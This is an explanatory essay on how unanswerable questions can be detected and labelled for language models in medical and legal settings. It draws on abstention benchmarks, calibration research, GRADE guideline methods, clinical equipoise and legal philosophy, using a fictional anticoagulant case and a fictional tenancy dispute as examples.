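# Detecting unknowns in medical and legal questions

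## What an unknown detector does, and what changes in medicine and law

An unknown detector is a method for flagging questions that should not get a definite answer, or a language model's answers to such questions. The model can then withhold a definite answer, or a person can check it. Researchers have developed most of these methods on general knowledge, mathematics and web questions, where it is fairly clear which questions have answers. Medicine and law are harder because anyone testing a detector there must first decide what counts as an unknown.

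Suppose a parent writes, "The leaflet says 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram. How much do I give my daughter?" The calculation is simple but requires the girl's weight, so a model that names a dose has invented the weight. Now suppose an employer asks whether a state's new statute on automated hiring tools covers a spreadsheet that ranks applicants by years of experience. The statute does not define "automated hiring tool", and no court that binds the state's judges has ruled on it, so more detail about the spreadsheet would not settle the question. The parent should therefore get a question about the girl's weight, and the employer should get the arguments on each side and a plain statement that the law is unsettled.

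### Abstention, coverage and risk

Both of those replies are abstentions, meaning that they withhold a definite answer. A system can abstain by saying that it can't give one, by asking for facts or by referring the question to a person. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts even a detailed reply as an abstention if it points out what makes the question unanswerable, and it distinguishes abstentions from refusals on grounds of safety or copyright.

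Deciding when to abstain requires some estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. The usual standard for such estimates is calibration, which means that stated confidence should match the share of answers that are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with a weather forecaster, an analogy they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. But calibration is not enough for a detector. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A detector also has to give doubtful answers lower scores than sound ones.

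In selective prediction, a system answers only when the score clears a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right has coverage of 100% and risk of 40%. If a higher threshold limits it to 50 answers, 45 of them right, coverage falls to 50% and risk falls to 10%. The model would have answered 15 of the 50 withheld questions correctly, so those 15 abstentions are needless.

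How often a model abstains is a poor guide to how well it detects unknowns. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain, then repeated the questions with the right answer replaced by another wrong one. When the right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained in 0.2% of its responses and ChatGPT Astra in 63.0%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. Astra abstained often, but mostly regardless of whether a right answer was available.

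### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

The 40 errors in the worked example may have different causes. Perhaps 20 were ordinary mistakes, and the other 20 came from questions with no definite answer, where any definite reply is an error. Using a single confidence threshold assumes that low confidence will identify both kinds. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested that assumption on five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

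The questions came from SelfAware, a 2023 collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. Wagner sorted them into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no answer. For each question he recorded the model's output confidence (roughly, how probable it made the words of its own answer) and its hidden state (the internal activations once it had read the question). He then trained a simple classifier on each signal and measured its AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Output confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions at only 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the hidden state. On a standardised scale for the Gemma model, confidence averaged 0.77 for correct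 answers but was similar for wrong answers (−0.23) and unanswerable questions (−0.05).

The hidden-state classifiers' near-perfect scores on SelfAware are due in large part to how the dataset was assembled. Its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, and a classifier that sees only the words of the question already reaches 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. On CREPE, the hidden-state classifiers scored between 0.69 and 0.73, and the confidence classifiers between 0.50 and 0.58. The confidence classifiers' low scores on SelfAware also have a partly arithmetical explanation. These models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right, so most of the "answerable" class consisted of wrong answers, which confidence cannot distinguish from the unanswerable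 class. A more accurate model might show a smaller gap, and Wagner makes no claim about models with 70 billion or more parameters.

The distinction still matters for what a system can guarantee. Wagner required a policy to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions the model would get wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, a threshold on confidence alone met both limits but let through only 5 of the 16 test questions that the model could answer correctly. Separate thresholds on confidence and answerability let through 12, and a single score combining both signals let through 13. Sixteen questions is a small sample, but the results support using both signals, with separate thresholds mainly adding a separate guarantee for each kind of error.

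When Wagner told the same Llama model to point out any false assumption in a question, it still distinguished poorly between questions with and without one, objecting to 74% of the former and 57% of the latter. Readers also can't rely on hedging to identify wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and that hedging separated right from wrong answers at an AUROC of 0.56. The parent's case resembles the paper's incomplete questions, which lacked a needed detail. Of 471 attempted answers to such questions, only 27 stated what they had assumed or noted the gap.

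It is less clear whether a model internally separates faulty questions from gaps in its own knowledge. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) locates directions in the activations of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B that control abstention, and finds that the directions for these two problems partly overlap. This is more consistent with related signals than with independent ones.

### How general benchmarks make their unknowns

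Each of these tests needs questions that someone has labelled unanswerable. For SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from 2018, crowd workers read Wikipedia passages and wrote questions that each passage seems to answer but does not. A question therefore counts as unanswerable if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Later collections used philosophical and speculative questions, or questions from real users in which annotators marked false assumptions.

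Kirichenko and colleagues brought together 20 such datasets, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted the questions into six groups: no agreed answer exists, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since the model was trained, the answer depends on personal viewpoint, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intent is unclear. They made three of the datasets themselves by taking mathematics and science problems from the established tests GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU and deleting everything before the final question, which removes information needed to answer it, such as the numbers in a calculation.

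They then measured recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of clinical cases. It was almost the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

The effect of reasoning fine-tuning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before answering, drew the most attention. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often made up the missing context. They expressed more uncertainty in their working but still gave definite final answers. Letting s1.1 reason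 for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention and sometimes made it worse.

Comparing each model with its own parent is a good design because it removes differences in size and pretraining. But the 24% comes from two open models, and varying the reasoning effort of o1 gave mixed results. An automatic judge decided what counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The harm is probably not a fixed property of reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the kind of reward matters.

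The problem persists in a somewhat newer test, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which uses questions about images and documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable image questions and GPT-5 on 4.9%. A strong instruction to abstain raised those rates to 41.5% and 37.2%, respectively, which suggests that much of the failure comes from how models interpret the task.

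### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces that habit to how developers train and grade models. It begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn little about a birthday that appears only once in its training data. By the paper's analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

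Later training should teach the model to admit such gaps, but the usual grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who picks models by their scores on such tests will tend to pick models that guess.

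The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is better than abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, it is worth answering above 50% confidence; with a penalty of 3, above 75%; and with a penalty of 9, above 90%.

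In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tried this on 4,326 short factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard in which each model produced two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but when each error lost a point, the same responses showed its score rising from 0.05 to 0.28. Whether the safeguard looks like progress therefore depends on the grading rule alone. When told the penalty for errors, all four models abstained more as it rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than a system that never answered.

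Giving credit for abstaining can also change how a model behaves when it is applied during training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen3 models partial credit for saying "I don't know" to mathematics problems. Simply adding that credit to standard training could produce a model that always abstained, so they changed the training objective to keep some pressure on the model to solve the problem. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, errors fell from 79.1% of all questions to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9% of questions were answered correctly before the change, so the cautious model answered at most about 27 questions in 100 (its coverage) and got at least a third of those wrong (its risk).

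The incentive argument is most persuasive for questions that have an answer, as competition problems and questions about birthdays do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error does not fit questions whose meaning depends on context the user has left out. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the work, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions are inherently unanswerable. Penalizing errors also requires a grader who knows which answers are errors.

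### Six kinds of unknown

For medical and legal questions it helps to divide the unknowns more finely than a general benchmark does.

- Model gap: the profession knows the answer, but the model does not.
- Missing facts: the answer depends on facts about the patient or client that nobody has given.
- Open question: nobody in the profession has an established answer, because adequate evidence or controlling authority (a statute or decision that the court must follow) does not exist.
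- Contested question: competent professionals with the same information give different answers.
- Outcome uncertainty: nobody can know in advance how this patient will fare or this court will rule, even with all available information.
- Superseded answer: the answer was correct until guidance, evidence or law changed.

With a model gap or a superseded answer, a right answer exists but the model lacks it. Output confidence has a fair chance of detecting a model gap. It may do badly with a superseded answer, because a model trained on many documents that state the old rule is likely to be confident in it. The other four kinds of unknown lie in the question itself, and Wagner found output confidence weakest at detecting unknowns of that sort.

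A detector that does well on general benchmarks may still fail on medical and legal questions, because the labels mean something different. Each label depends on a reference standard, the source used to decide whether an answer is right, wrong or unknown. For SQuAD 2.0, that source is a passage from an encyclopedia. Kirichenko and colleagues count a question's answer as unknown if no "documented, commonly agreed-upon answer" exists, which works well enough for the number of grains of sand on a beach. In law, even if all commentators agree, a question remains open until a court with authority decides it, possibly against them. In medicine, an answer can appear in every textbook and still rest on evidence that a guideline panel would call inadequate. The label "subjective" doesn't fit the contested questions either, because two cardiologists who disagree about an operation aren't expressing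 personal taste.

The easiest way to create an unknown is to delete context, but the effect depends on the question. Nobody can do a sum without its numbers, whereas a physician may well choose the same treatment after a blood result is removed from the patient's history. The 20 datasets include no legal set, and on the clinical one, MediQ, models almost never abstained where the label called for it. The models may have made up the missing findings, but in some cases the remaining findings may have been enough. A clinician would need to judge which cases those were.

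## What counts as an unknown in a clinical question

Whether a clinical question has an answer depends on exactly what the person is asking. Suppose a woman writes to a language model, "My mother is 78 and has atrial fibrillation. She had a bleed last month. Should she go back on her blood thinner?" Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart. A clot can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Blood thinners, or anticoagulants, make clots less likely but bleeding more likely. Small changes to the daughter's question produce each of the six kinds of unknown. The mother and the figures about her below are fictional.

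### Six versions of one question

The question is missing facts. The daughter hasn't said where her mother bled, how badly, or whether doctors found and treated the cause. A healed stomach ulcer is very different from a bleed in the brain. The answer also depends on her mother's kidney function, because the kidneys help clear some of these drugs, and on whether she takes other medicines that promote bleeding, such as ibuprofen. A competent clinician would ask about all of this and order blood tests for whatever the family can't supply.

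Now suppose the daughter fills in these details and adds that the cardiologist has decided to restart apixaban, a common anticoagulant. She wants to know the dose, which depends on age, weight and kidney function under a rule in the drug's prescribing information. A doctor who doesn't remember the rule looks it up. If a model gets the dose wrong, it has a model gap, since any pharmacist could give the right answer.

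The daughter might ask instead whether aspirin would do, because an aunt with the same condition took it for years. Aspirin was once a respectable option. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, part of a series on how expert panels write treatment guidelines, used the choice between an anticoagulant and aspirin as an example of a close decision for patients at moderate risk of stroke. On the risk score they used, a 78-year-old with no other risk factors falls into that group. Guideline panels have since turned against aspirin for this purpose, so the answer "aspirin is a reasonable alternative" is now superseded. The clinician needs to check the current guideline, but a doctor who learned the old rule may see no reason to.

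The question would be open if the mother had a rare inherited bleeding disorder and a literature search found only a few reports of single patients with both conditions. The answer would not be in any blood test or textbook, because nobody has gathered the evidence. A good reply would state this, explain what doctors infer from more common disorders, and refer her to a specialist.

The question becomes contested if the bleed was in her brain and her doctors disagree. Her neurologist would leave the drug off and her cardiologist would restart it, though both have seen the same scans and read the same trials. An honest clinician would explain the disagreement to the family, offer them the choice and perhaps ask the two specialists to confer. Anyone testing a model on such a case must decide what to do with the minority view. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of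 AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that if three doctors in five favour restarting, another doctor has only a 60% chance of matching the majority label.

Finally, the daughter might ask whether her mother will have a stroke if she stays off the drug. Even doctors who agree completely about the treatment can only explain the odds with and without it. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine*, Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) give the spread of cancer, remission and flare-ups of multiple sclerosis as medical examples of aleatoric uncertainty. They attribute the flare-ups to "random factors" such as environmental influences, but some of those may look less random once researchers learn to measure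 them. Outcome uncertainty therefore depends on what information anyone can obtain now.

### How medicine classifies its uncertainty

The six kinds differ mainly in what would resolve them. Medicine's own classifications have other aims. In *Varieties of uncertainty in health care*, Han, Klein and Arora (2011) proposed a taxonomy because the field used "uncertainty" in many senses and had no unified concept of it. The taxonomy classifies an uncertainty by its source, the issue it concerns and who has it.

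The three sources are probability, ambiguity and complexity. Probability means that an outcome is unpredictable, such as the mother's stroke. Ambiguity is a lack of reliable or adequate information about the odds, as with the rare bleeding disorder. Complexity means that a situation is hard to grasp because many things interact, as in a patient with five diseases and eleven medicines. The issue may be scientific (whether the drug works), practical (which clinic will monitor it) or personal (what a disabling stroke would mean for the life she wants to lead).

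This taxonomy counts far more as uncertain than a typical question-answering benchmark does. For example, a patient who doesn't know which doctor is in charge of her care is uncertain, even if the receptionist could tell her. But such classifications can also miss things that a detector should catch. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, a systematic review, found that the literature treats diagnostic uncertainty partly as a perception, which varies with a clinician's training, experience and tolerance of risk. On that view, a doctor who confidently prescribes aspirin from an old guideline is not uncertain.

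*Navigating the uncertainty* describes another objection, from Pomare and colleagues, who compared the taxonomy with 94 articles on health care. They added two sources, ethical uncertainty and uncertainty about health systems, and argued that the sources overlap in practice. The mother's case supports their argument about overlap. Her doctors may be waiting for a test result, disagree about what to do when it arrives, and be unable to predict her outcome whatever they do, so a test set with one label per question would misdescribe her case.

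GRADE, a widely used system for writing guidelines, has a narrower purpose. A panel of experts uses it to make two separate judgements. One is the certainty of the evidence, meaning how confident the panel is in the estimated effect of a treatment. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* reproduces the definitions of the four levels of certainty. High certainty means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but might be substantially different. Low certainty means it may well be substantially different, and very low certainty means it is likely to be substantially different.

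The other judgement is the strength of the recommendation. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, a strong recommendation suggests that all or almost all people would choose the treatment. In the European Society for Organ Transplantation's guideline on chronic lung allograft dysfunction (2026), a weak or conditional recommendation means that most informed people would choose the treatment but a substantial number would not.

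In the *GRADE Handbook*, Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) call separating the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation GRADE's defining feature. Their example is a type of advanced lung cancer that surgeons can't remove. Several randomized trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average but causes more side effects. The certainty of this evidence is high, yet a panel may make only a weak recommendation because some patients would forgo the extra months to avoid the side effects.

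A recommendation can also be strong when the evidence is weak. *Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted*, a table from the article by Andrews and colleagues, includes a case close to the mother's: a patient on warfarin, an older anticoagulant, who is bleeding inside the skull. Doctors can give vitamin K or plasma to restore clotting. The evidence of benefit is weak, but the bleeding is life-threatening, so a panel may still strongly recommend treatment. According to MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, GRADE has five such exceptions, and in each the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Guyatt (2025) writes in *Core GRADE 7* that when certainty is low, recommendations should be conditional in all but special circumstances.

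Panels often make these exceptions. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined 202 recommendations in eight national guidelines. Almost three-quarters were strong, and 64% of the strong ones rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Most of those fitted one of the five exceptions, but none of the guidelines explicitly cited one. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations in US Medical Society Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 7,582 recommendations from 2019 to 2023 and found that three-quarters of the strong ones had evidence rated weaker than their strength, though that evidence was not necessarily poor. Labelling every low-certainty question in a guideline-based test set "unknown" would therefore mark as unanswerable many questions that expert panels had answered firmly.

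### Doubt that no single doctor feels

Clinical equipoise, a concept from the ethics of clinical trials, describes whether doctors agree, which neither of GRADE's ratings directly records. A randomized trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, which seems wrong if the doctor running it believes one treatment is better. The traditional answer was that the doctor must have no preference, a state called equipoise. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that this version, which he called theoretical equipoise, is too fragile to be useful. It requires the evidence for each treatment to balance exactly, so a hunch or the first pair of results can upset it.

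Freedman proposed that trials should depend instead on clinical equipoise, which exists when expert clinicians have no consensus about which treatment is better. Individual doctors can firmly prefer one treatment as long as they recognise that colleagues they consider competent prefer the other. The neurologist and the cardiologist are in this position, so the question would be unsettled even if each were sure of the answer. Clinical equipoise ends once the evidence is so strong that no open-minded clinician who knew it would still favour the worse treatment.

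Freedman locates the doubt in the medical community rather than in the individual doctor because medical competence is a shared standard. Doctors earn their licences by showing that they have mastered what the profession knows, and malpractice cases compare a doctor's conduct with that of other doctors. A private preference that wouldn't persuade colleagues doesn't have the same authority. Chance also largely determines whether a patient sees a doctor who prefers one treatment or an equally competent one who prefers the other. Freedman concluded that the doctor should explain the disagreement and, if the doctor's own preference is more than a hunch, may have to disclose that too. This is good advice for anyone answering a contested question, including a model, because a model that gave every family the cardiologist's view would hide the disagreement from all of them.

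Clinical equipoise can be absent even when there are no good trials. Freedman's example is Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy. Its supporters pressed for trials, but he held that a trial would be unethical because no experts backed the treatment. In his view, agreement among experts settled the question.

Rid and Miller, arguing the negative side in a later debate, say the rule that a trial needs equipoise to be ethical was a mistake from the start. Someone could accept their argument and still use Freedman's observation that a profession can be divided when none of its members is in doubt.

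Applied to some of the questions above, the three schemes would give roughly these verdicts:

| Question | Source of uncertainty (Han and colleagues) | GRADE certainty | GRADE recommendation | Clinical equipoise (Freedman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse warfarin during a bleed in the skull? | Ambiguity | Low or very low | Strong | Absent if experts agree |
| Add chemotherapy for the lung cancer? | Mainly probability | High | Conditional | Absent if experts agree |
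| Restart an anticoagulant despite a rare bleeding disorder? | Ambiguity | Very low | Conditional or none | Present if experts are divided |
| Will this patient have a stroke? | Probability | Rates the evidence on groups, not her outcome | None | Does not apply |

In the warfarin case, a detector trained on certainty ratings would learn to withhold advice in an emergency, while one trained on expert agreement would learn to give it. Certainty ratings suit questions about how large an effect is. The strength of the recommendation is a better label for questions about what to do, as long as the test's builders also check whether a conditional recommendation reflects poor evidence or differences between patients.

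### When the answer depends on the patient's values

A yes-or-no label works poorly when the evidence is good but patients reasonably want different things. Suppose that, for every 100 people like the mother, a year on an anticoagulant prevents two strokes and causes four additional serious bleeds. The decision then depends on how much worse she considers a stroke than a serious bleed. If she would accept up to *w* serious bleeds to avoid one stroke, and the drug prevents *s* strokes and causes *b* bleeds, the benefit outweighs the harm when *w* is greater than *b*/*s*, which here is 4/2, or 2.

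Andrews and colleagues report that a panel of the American College of Chest Physicians assumed that a typical patient would value preventing one stroke as much as avoiding three serious gut bleeds. If the mother shares those priorities, she should restart the drug, because it causes only two such bleeds for each stroke it prevents. If she dreads a stroke and a bleed equally, she should decline. Either choice can follow correctly from the same evidence. Marking "yes" as the right answer would penalize a good answer to a patient who dreads the two equally, while marking the question "unknown" would give no credit for knowing how many strokes and bleeds to expect. The best reply gives those numbers and explains which priorities favour each choice.

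The same question may not depend on patients' values at all if the numbers change. If the drug caused only one additional serious bleed for every two strokes it prevented, the break-even point would be 0.5, and a clinician could tell that both patients should take it without asking what they prefer. Whether values matter can also vary with the population. Andrews and colleagues observe that young patients with lymphoma will invariably put longer life ahead of avoiding the side effects of chemotherapy, whereas some older patients will and others won't.

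A patient's values are a different kind of unknown from a missing fact like her weight. The mother may have no settled preference until someone explains what a serious bleed involves, and her decision may depend on how they explain it. A model can't safely fill in the typical value either. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that systematic studies of what patients value are scarce, so panels often aren't sure what is typical.

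Freedman saw less room for the patient's values. The philosopher Arthur Schafer had argued that the patient's values could restore equipoise when the doctor preferred one treatment, since the final choice was the patient's. Freedman replied that a competent doctor's judgement already takes account of this patient and the quality of life she could have, so offering a treatment the doctor thinks is worse for her is bad medicine even if she would agree to it. This is convincing when one option is worse on any sensible view. In the anticoagulant example, though, the doctor can't tell which option is worse for the mother until she has said how she weighs strokes against bleeds. Freedman was discussing who may enter a trial, and GRADE's approach fits ordinary care better. Under the transplant society's guideline, clinicians applying a conditional recommendation should acknowledge that different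 choices may suit different patients and take time to decide with them.

### When good evidence about groups does not settle one case

Suppose 5 of every 100 people like the mother would have a stroke within a year without the drug, and 3 would have one with it. If the drug causes no strokes, 95 would not have a stroke either way, 3 would have one either way, and 2 would avoid one only by taking the drug. Nobody can say in advance which group she belongs to. If she takes the drug and has no stroke, nobody can say afterwards whether the drug prevented one, because she may have been one of the 95.

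Three similar questions need different labels. "Does the drug prevent strokes in people like her?" has a well-supported answer, but "Will it prevent a stroke in her?" does not. "Should she take it?" can still have a definite answer, since a chance of benefit may be reason enough to take a drug. A detector that flags all three because each concerns an uncertain future abstains needlessly on two of them.

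Besides chance, group evidence is hard to apply because the mother belongs to many groups: people with atrial fibrillation, women of 78, and people who bled last month. Each may have a different rate of stroke, and if the trials enrolled few patients who had recently bled, their average may not suit her. *Conceptual, methodological, and ethical problems in communicating uncertainty in clinical evidence* (2013) describes doubt about whether a probability is itself reliable or adequate as second-order uncertainty. Andrews and colleagues note that GRADE allows for a similar doubt, since a panel may be very confident of the untreated risk in one setting and not at all confident in another, which can lower its certainty rating.

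A clinician would treat these two problems differently. Research on people who have recently bled could improve the estimate, but even with a perfect estimate of 5 in 100, the mother wouldn't know whether she will be one of the 5. So a careful reply includes the odds, a description of the patients they come from, and a warning if she differs from those patients.

### Whether clinicians have to act anyway

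A doctor might object that this sorting makes no practical difference, because tonight the mother will either take a tablet or not. There is much truth in that. Not prescribing the drug is also a decision, and it carries a risk of stroke. A doctor who says "we don't know" and ends the appointment has in effect made that decision.

A doctor can decide what to do tonight without claiming to have answered the original question. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* lists what clinicians do when they can't yet start definitive treatment. They may take a fuller history, order more tests, refer the patient, arrange an early follow-up, admit her to hospital, try a treatment to see whether it helps, or wait. Family doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics for the patient to use only if the illness doesn't improve, so they don't have to know at the appointment whether she will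 need them. *How, why and when are delayed (back-up) antibiotic prescriptions used in primary care?* examines this practice.

The need to act can also lead doctors to answer too soon. The review of delayed prescriptions says that fear of missing a diagnosis or facing a complaint may lead doctors to prescribe antibiotics immediately. The review of diagnostic uncertainty warns that handling uncertainty badly can contribute to delayed diagnoses and to unnecessary tests or treatment. Guideline panels have more freedom than a doctor treating a patient. The *GRADE Handbook* allows them to make no recommendation or to recommend a treatment only within research, although *Evidence-Based Medicine and Good Clinical Practice in Research in Pediatric and Adolescent Medicine* says that GRADE encourages explicit recommendations whenever feasible.

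Clinicians must therefore act, but they don't always have to give a definite answer to the question asked. A language model has fewer actions available. A chatbot can't examine the mother, and "wait and see" is only a safe plan if someone is going to check on her. It can usually still ask a question or tell the daughter whom to contact and how soon. Suppose the daughter writes that her mother, now back on the anticoagulant, has had black, tarry stools since this morning. The cause is unknown, and a model shouldn't guess at it, but black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the gut, so the model should say that the mother needs urgent medical care now. A test that gave full marks for "I can't tell what is causing this" would reward a reply that left out that advice.

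## What counts as an unknown in a legal question

A lawyer who has every relevant fact may still be unable to give a definite answer, because the law itself can be unclear. Suppose a tenant writes to a language model, "I've started teaching piano in my flat and my landlord has told me to leave. Can he do that?" At least six things could prevent a definite answer. The tenant, landlord, statute and courts in this example are fictional.

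### Where legal uncertainty comes from

The tenant hasn't said where she lives. In some US states a landlord needs a good reason to remove a tenant, while in many others he can simply decline to renew a lease that has run out. Her location therefore determines which rule applies, whereas a patient's weight changes the number that goes into a dosing rule. She may not realise that her location matters. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people who handle their cases without a lawyer may omit facts because they don't understand which ones count. It cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models given incomplete prompts silently assumed the missing details and answered 41.1% of the time. A model that assumed the tenant's location could accurately describe a state's law that doesn't apply to her.

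Suppose a state statute lets a landlord end a tenancy only for "good cause", and courts there treat regular noise at midnight as good cause. The landlord says a tenant plays music until midnight, and she says she stops at six. A lawyer could tell her who would win on either account without knowing which is true. A model usually has only the user's account, so its answer should include the caveat that it assumes a judge will believe her.

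Even if both sides agree that a tenant who teaches three piano pupils a week stops at six, the words "good cause" don't settle whether the lessons are reason enough to evict her. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of decisions on unemployment benefits, lists "good cause" among the vague standards that people must interpret against specific facts. Two competent lawyers may well disagree about the lessons, which makes the question contested.

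The tenant might also turn out to be a subtenant, who rents from another tenant instead of from the owner. The statute protects "tenants" without mentioning subtenants, and no appeals court in the state has ruled on whether it covers them, so the question is open. A lawyer could search every database and find only an academic article and a decision from another state, neither of which the local judge has to follow. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tests models on a different problem, in which the right ruling exists and could be looked up but is missing from the options.

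Suppose two appeals courts of equal rank have ruled on subtenants. The northern court held that the statute protects them, the southern court held that it doesn't, and the state's supreme court hasn't resolved the conflict. Labeling the question "contested" isn't enough if trial judges must follow the appeals court for their own region, because the law is then settled in both regions, protecting subtenants in the north but not in the south. The question is open only in the east, where the appeals court hasn't ruled. US federal courts work in much this way, so a federal statute can have different settled meanings in different regions until the Supreme Court intervenes. In California, a trial judge may choose between conflicting appellate decisions, so the result depends on the judge. A test question about conflicting courts therefore needs to specify a place, and also a date because the supreme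 court may later overrule one side.

Finally, suppose the landlord wins, but the statute lets the judge give the tenant up to six months to move. One judge usually allows one month and another allows five. This is outcome uncertainty, because the legislature left the number to the judge and legal research can't produce a right answer.

It is hard to say how much of the uncertainty in real lawsuits comes from judges. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), Lera, Firouzi and colleagues assembled 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. They trained a statistical model on the earlier 80% and tested it on the rest, using only documents filed before each case ended. For each document, the model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. Once the model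 had the record and the results of similar cases, adding the identities of the judge and law firms did little to improve its predictions. Lera and colleagues caution that a judge's influence may already show up in those results.

Giving the model more information didn't improve its forecasts for the hardest cases. The law may have given no clear answer, or the decisive facts may never have reached the court file. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so a case being unpredictable doesn't necessarily mean the law is unsettled.

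### The dispute over right answers

Legal philosophers have long disputed whether a question like the subtenant's has an answer that nobody has found, or no answer at all. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have an "open texture". As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, Hart thought that a rule has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra where its application is doubtful. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly keeps out cars, but it is less clear whether it keeps out bicycles or toy cars. In the penumbra, a judge has to exercise discretion and choose an answer that the existing law doesn't supply.

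Discretion in Hart's sense is a reasoned choice. In a passage on rule-making bodies, reproduced on the University of Oxford's law blog (2024), he describes the result as "a reasonable compromise between many conflicting interests". The penumbra can also shrink. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes how precedents accumulate around a disputed phrase until lawyers can place new cases among them. Once courts have ruled on bicycles and pushchairs, for example, a judge can compare a scooter with them.

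Ronald Dworkin thought judges in such cases were still looking for an answer. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Few legislators thought about the question when they voted, and the legislators are now divided too. Dworkin defends the view, which he calls unpopular, that the question of whether Tom's contract is valid may well have a right answer.

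Dworkin's argument starts from how lawyers use terms such as "valid contract", "liable" and "crime". A judge has a duty to enforce a valid contract and a duty to refuse to enforce an invalid one. Dworkin agrees that a legislature could create a third category, for example by calling contracts with people aged 16 to 20 "inchoate" and leaving their enforcement to the judge. But lawyers treat "not valid" as the opposite of "valid", and he argues that the concept of validity exists to leave no gap between the two. He accepts that judges have discretion where the law grants it, as when a statute allows a sentence of three to five years. So even on his view, the tenant's moving date has no single right answer.

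A more serious objection is that neither "valid" nor "not valid" may be true of the contract, just as a man on the border of middle age may be neither clearly middle-aged nor clearly not. The argument is that a question has no answer if nobody can prove one once all the ordinary facts are known. Dworkin replies by describing a game in which players debate questions about David Copperfield that Dickens left open. The better answer is the one that better explains what David does and says in the novel. The players can't prove their answers, but they can give reasons and recognise a strong argument on the other side.

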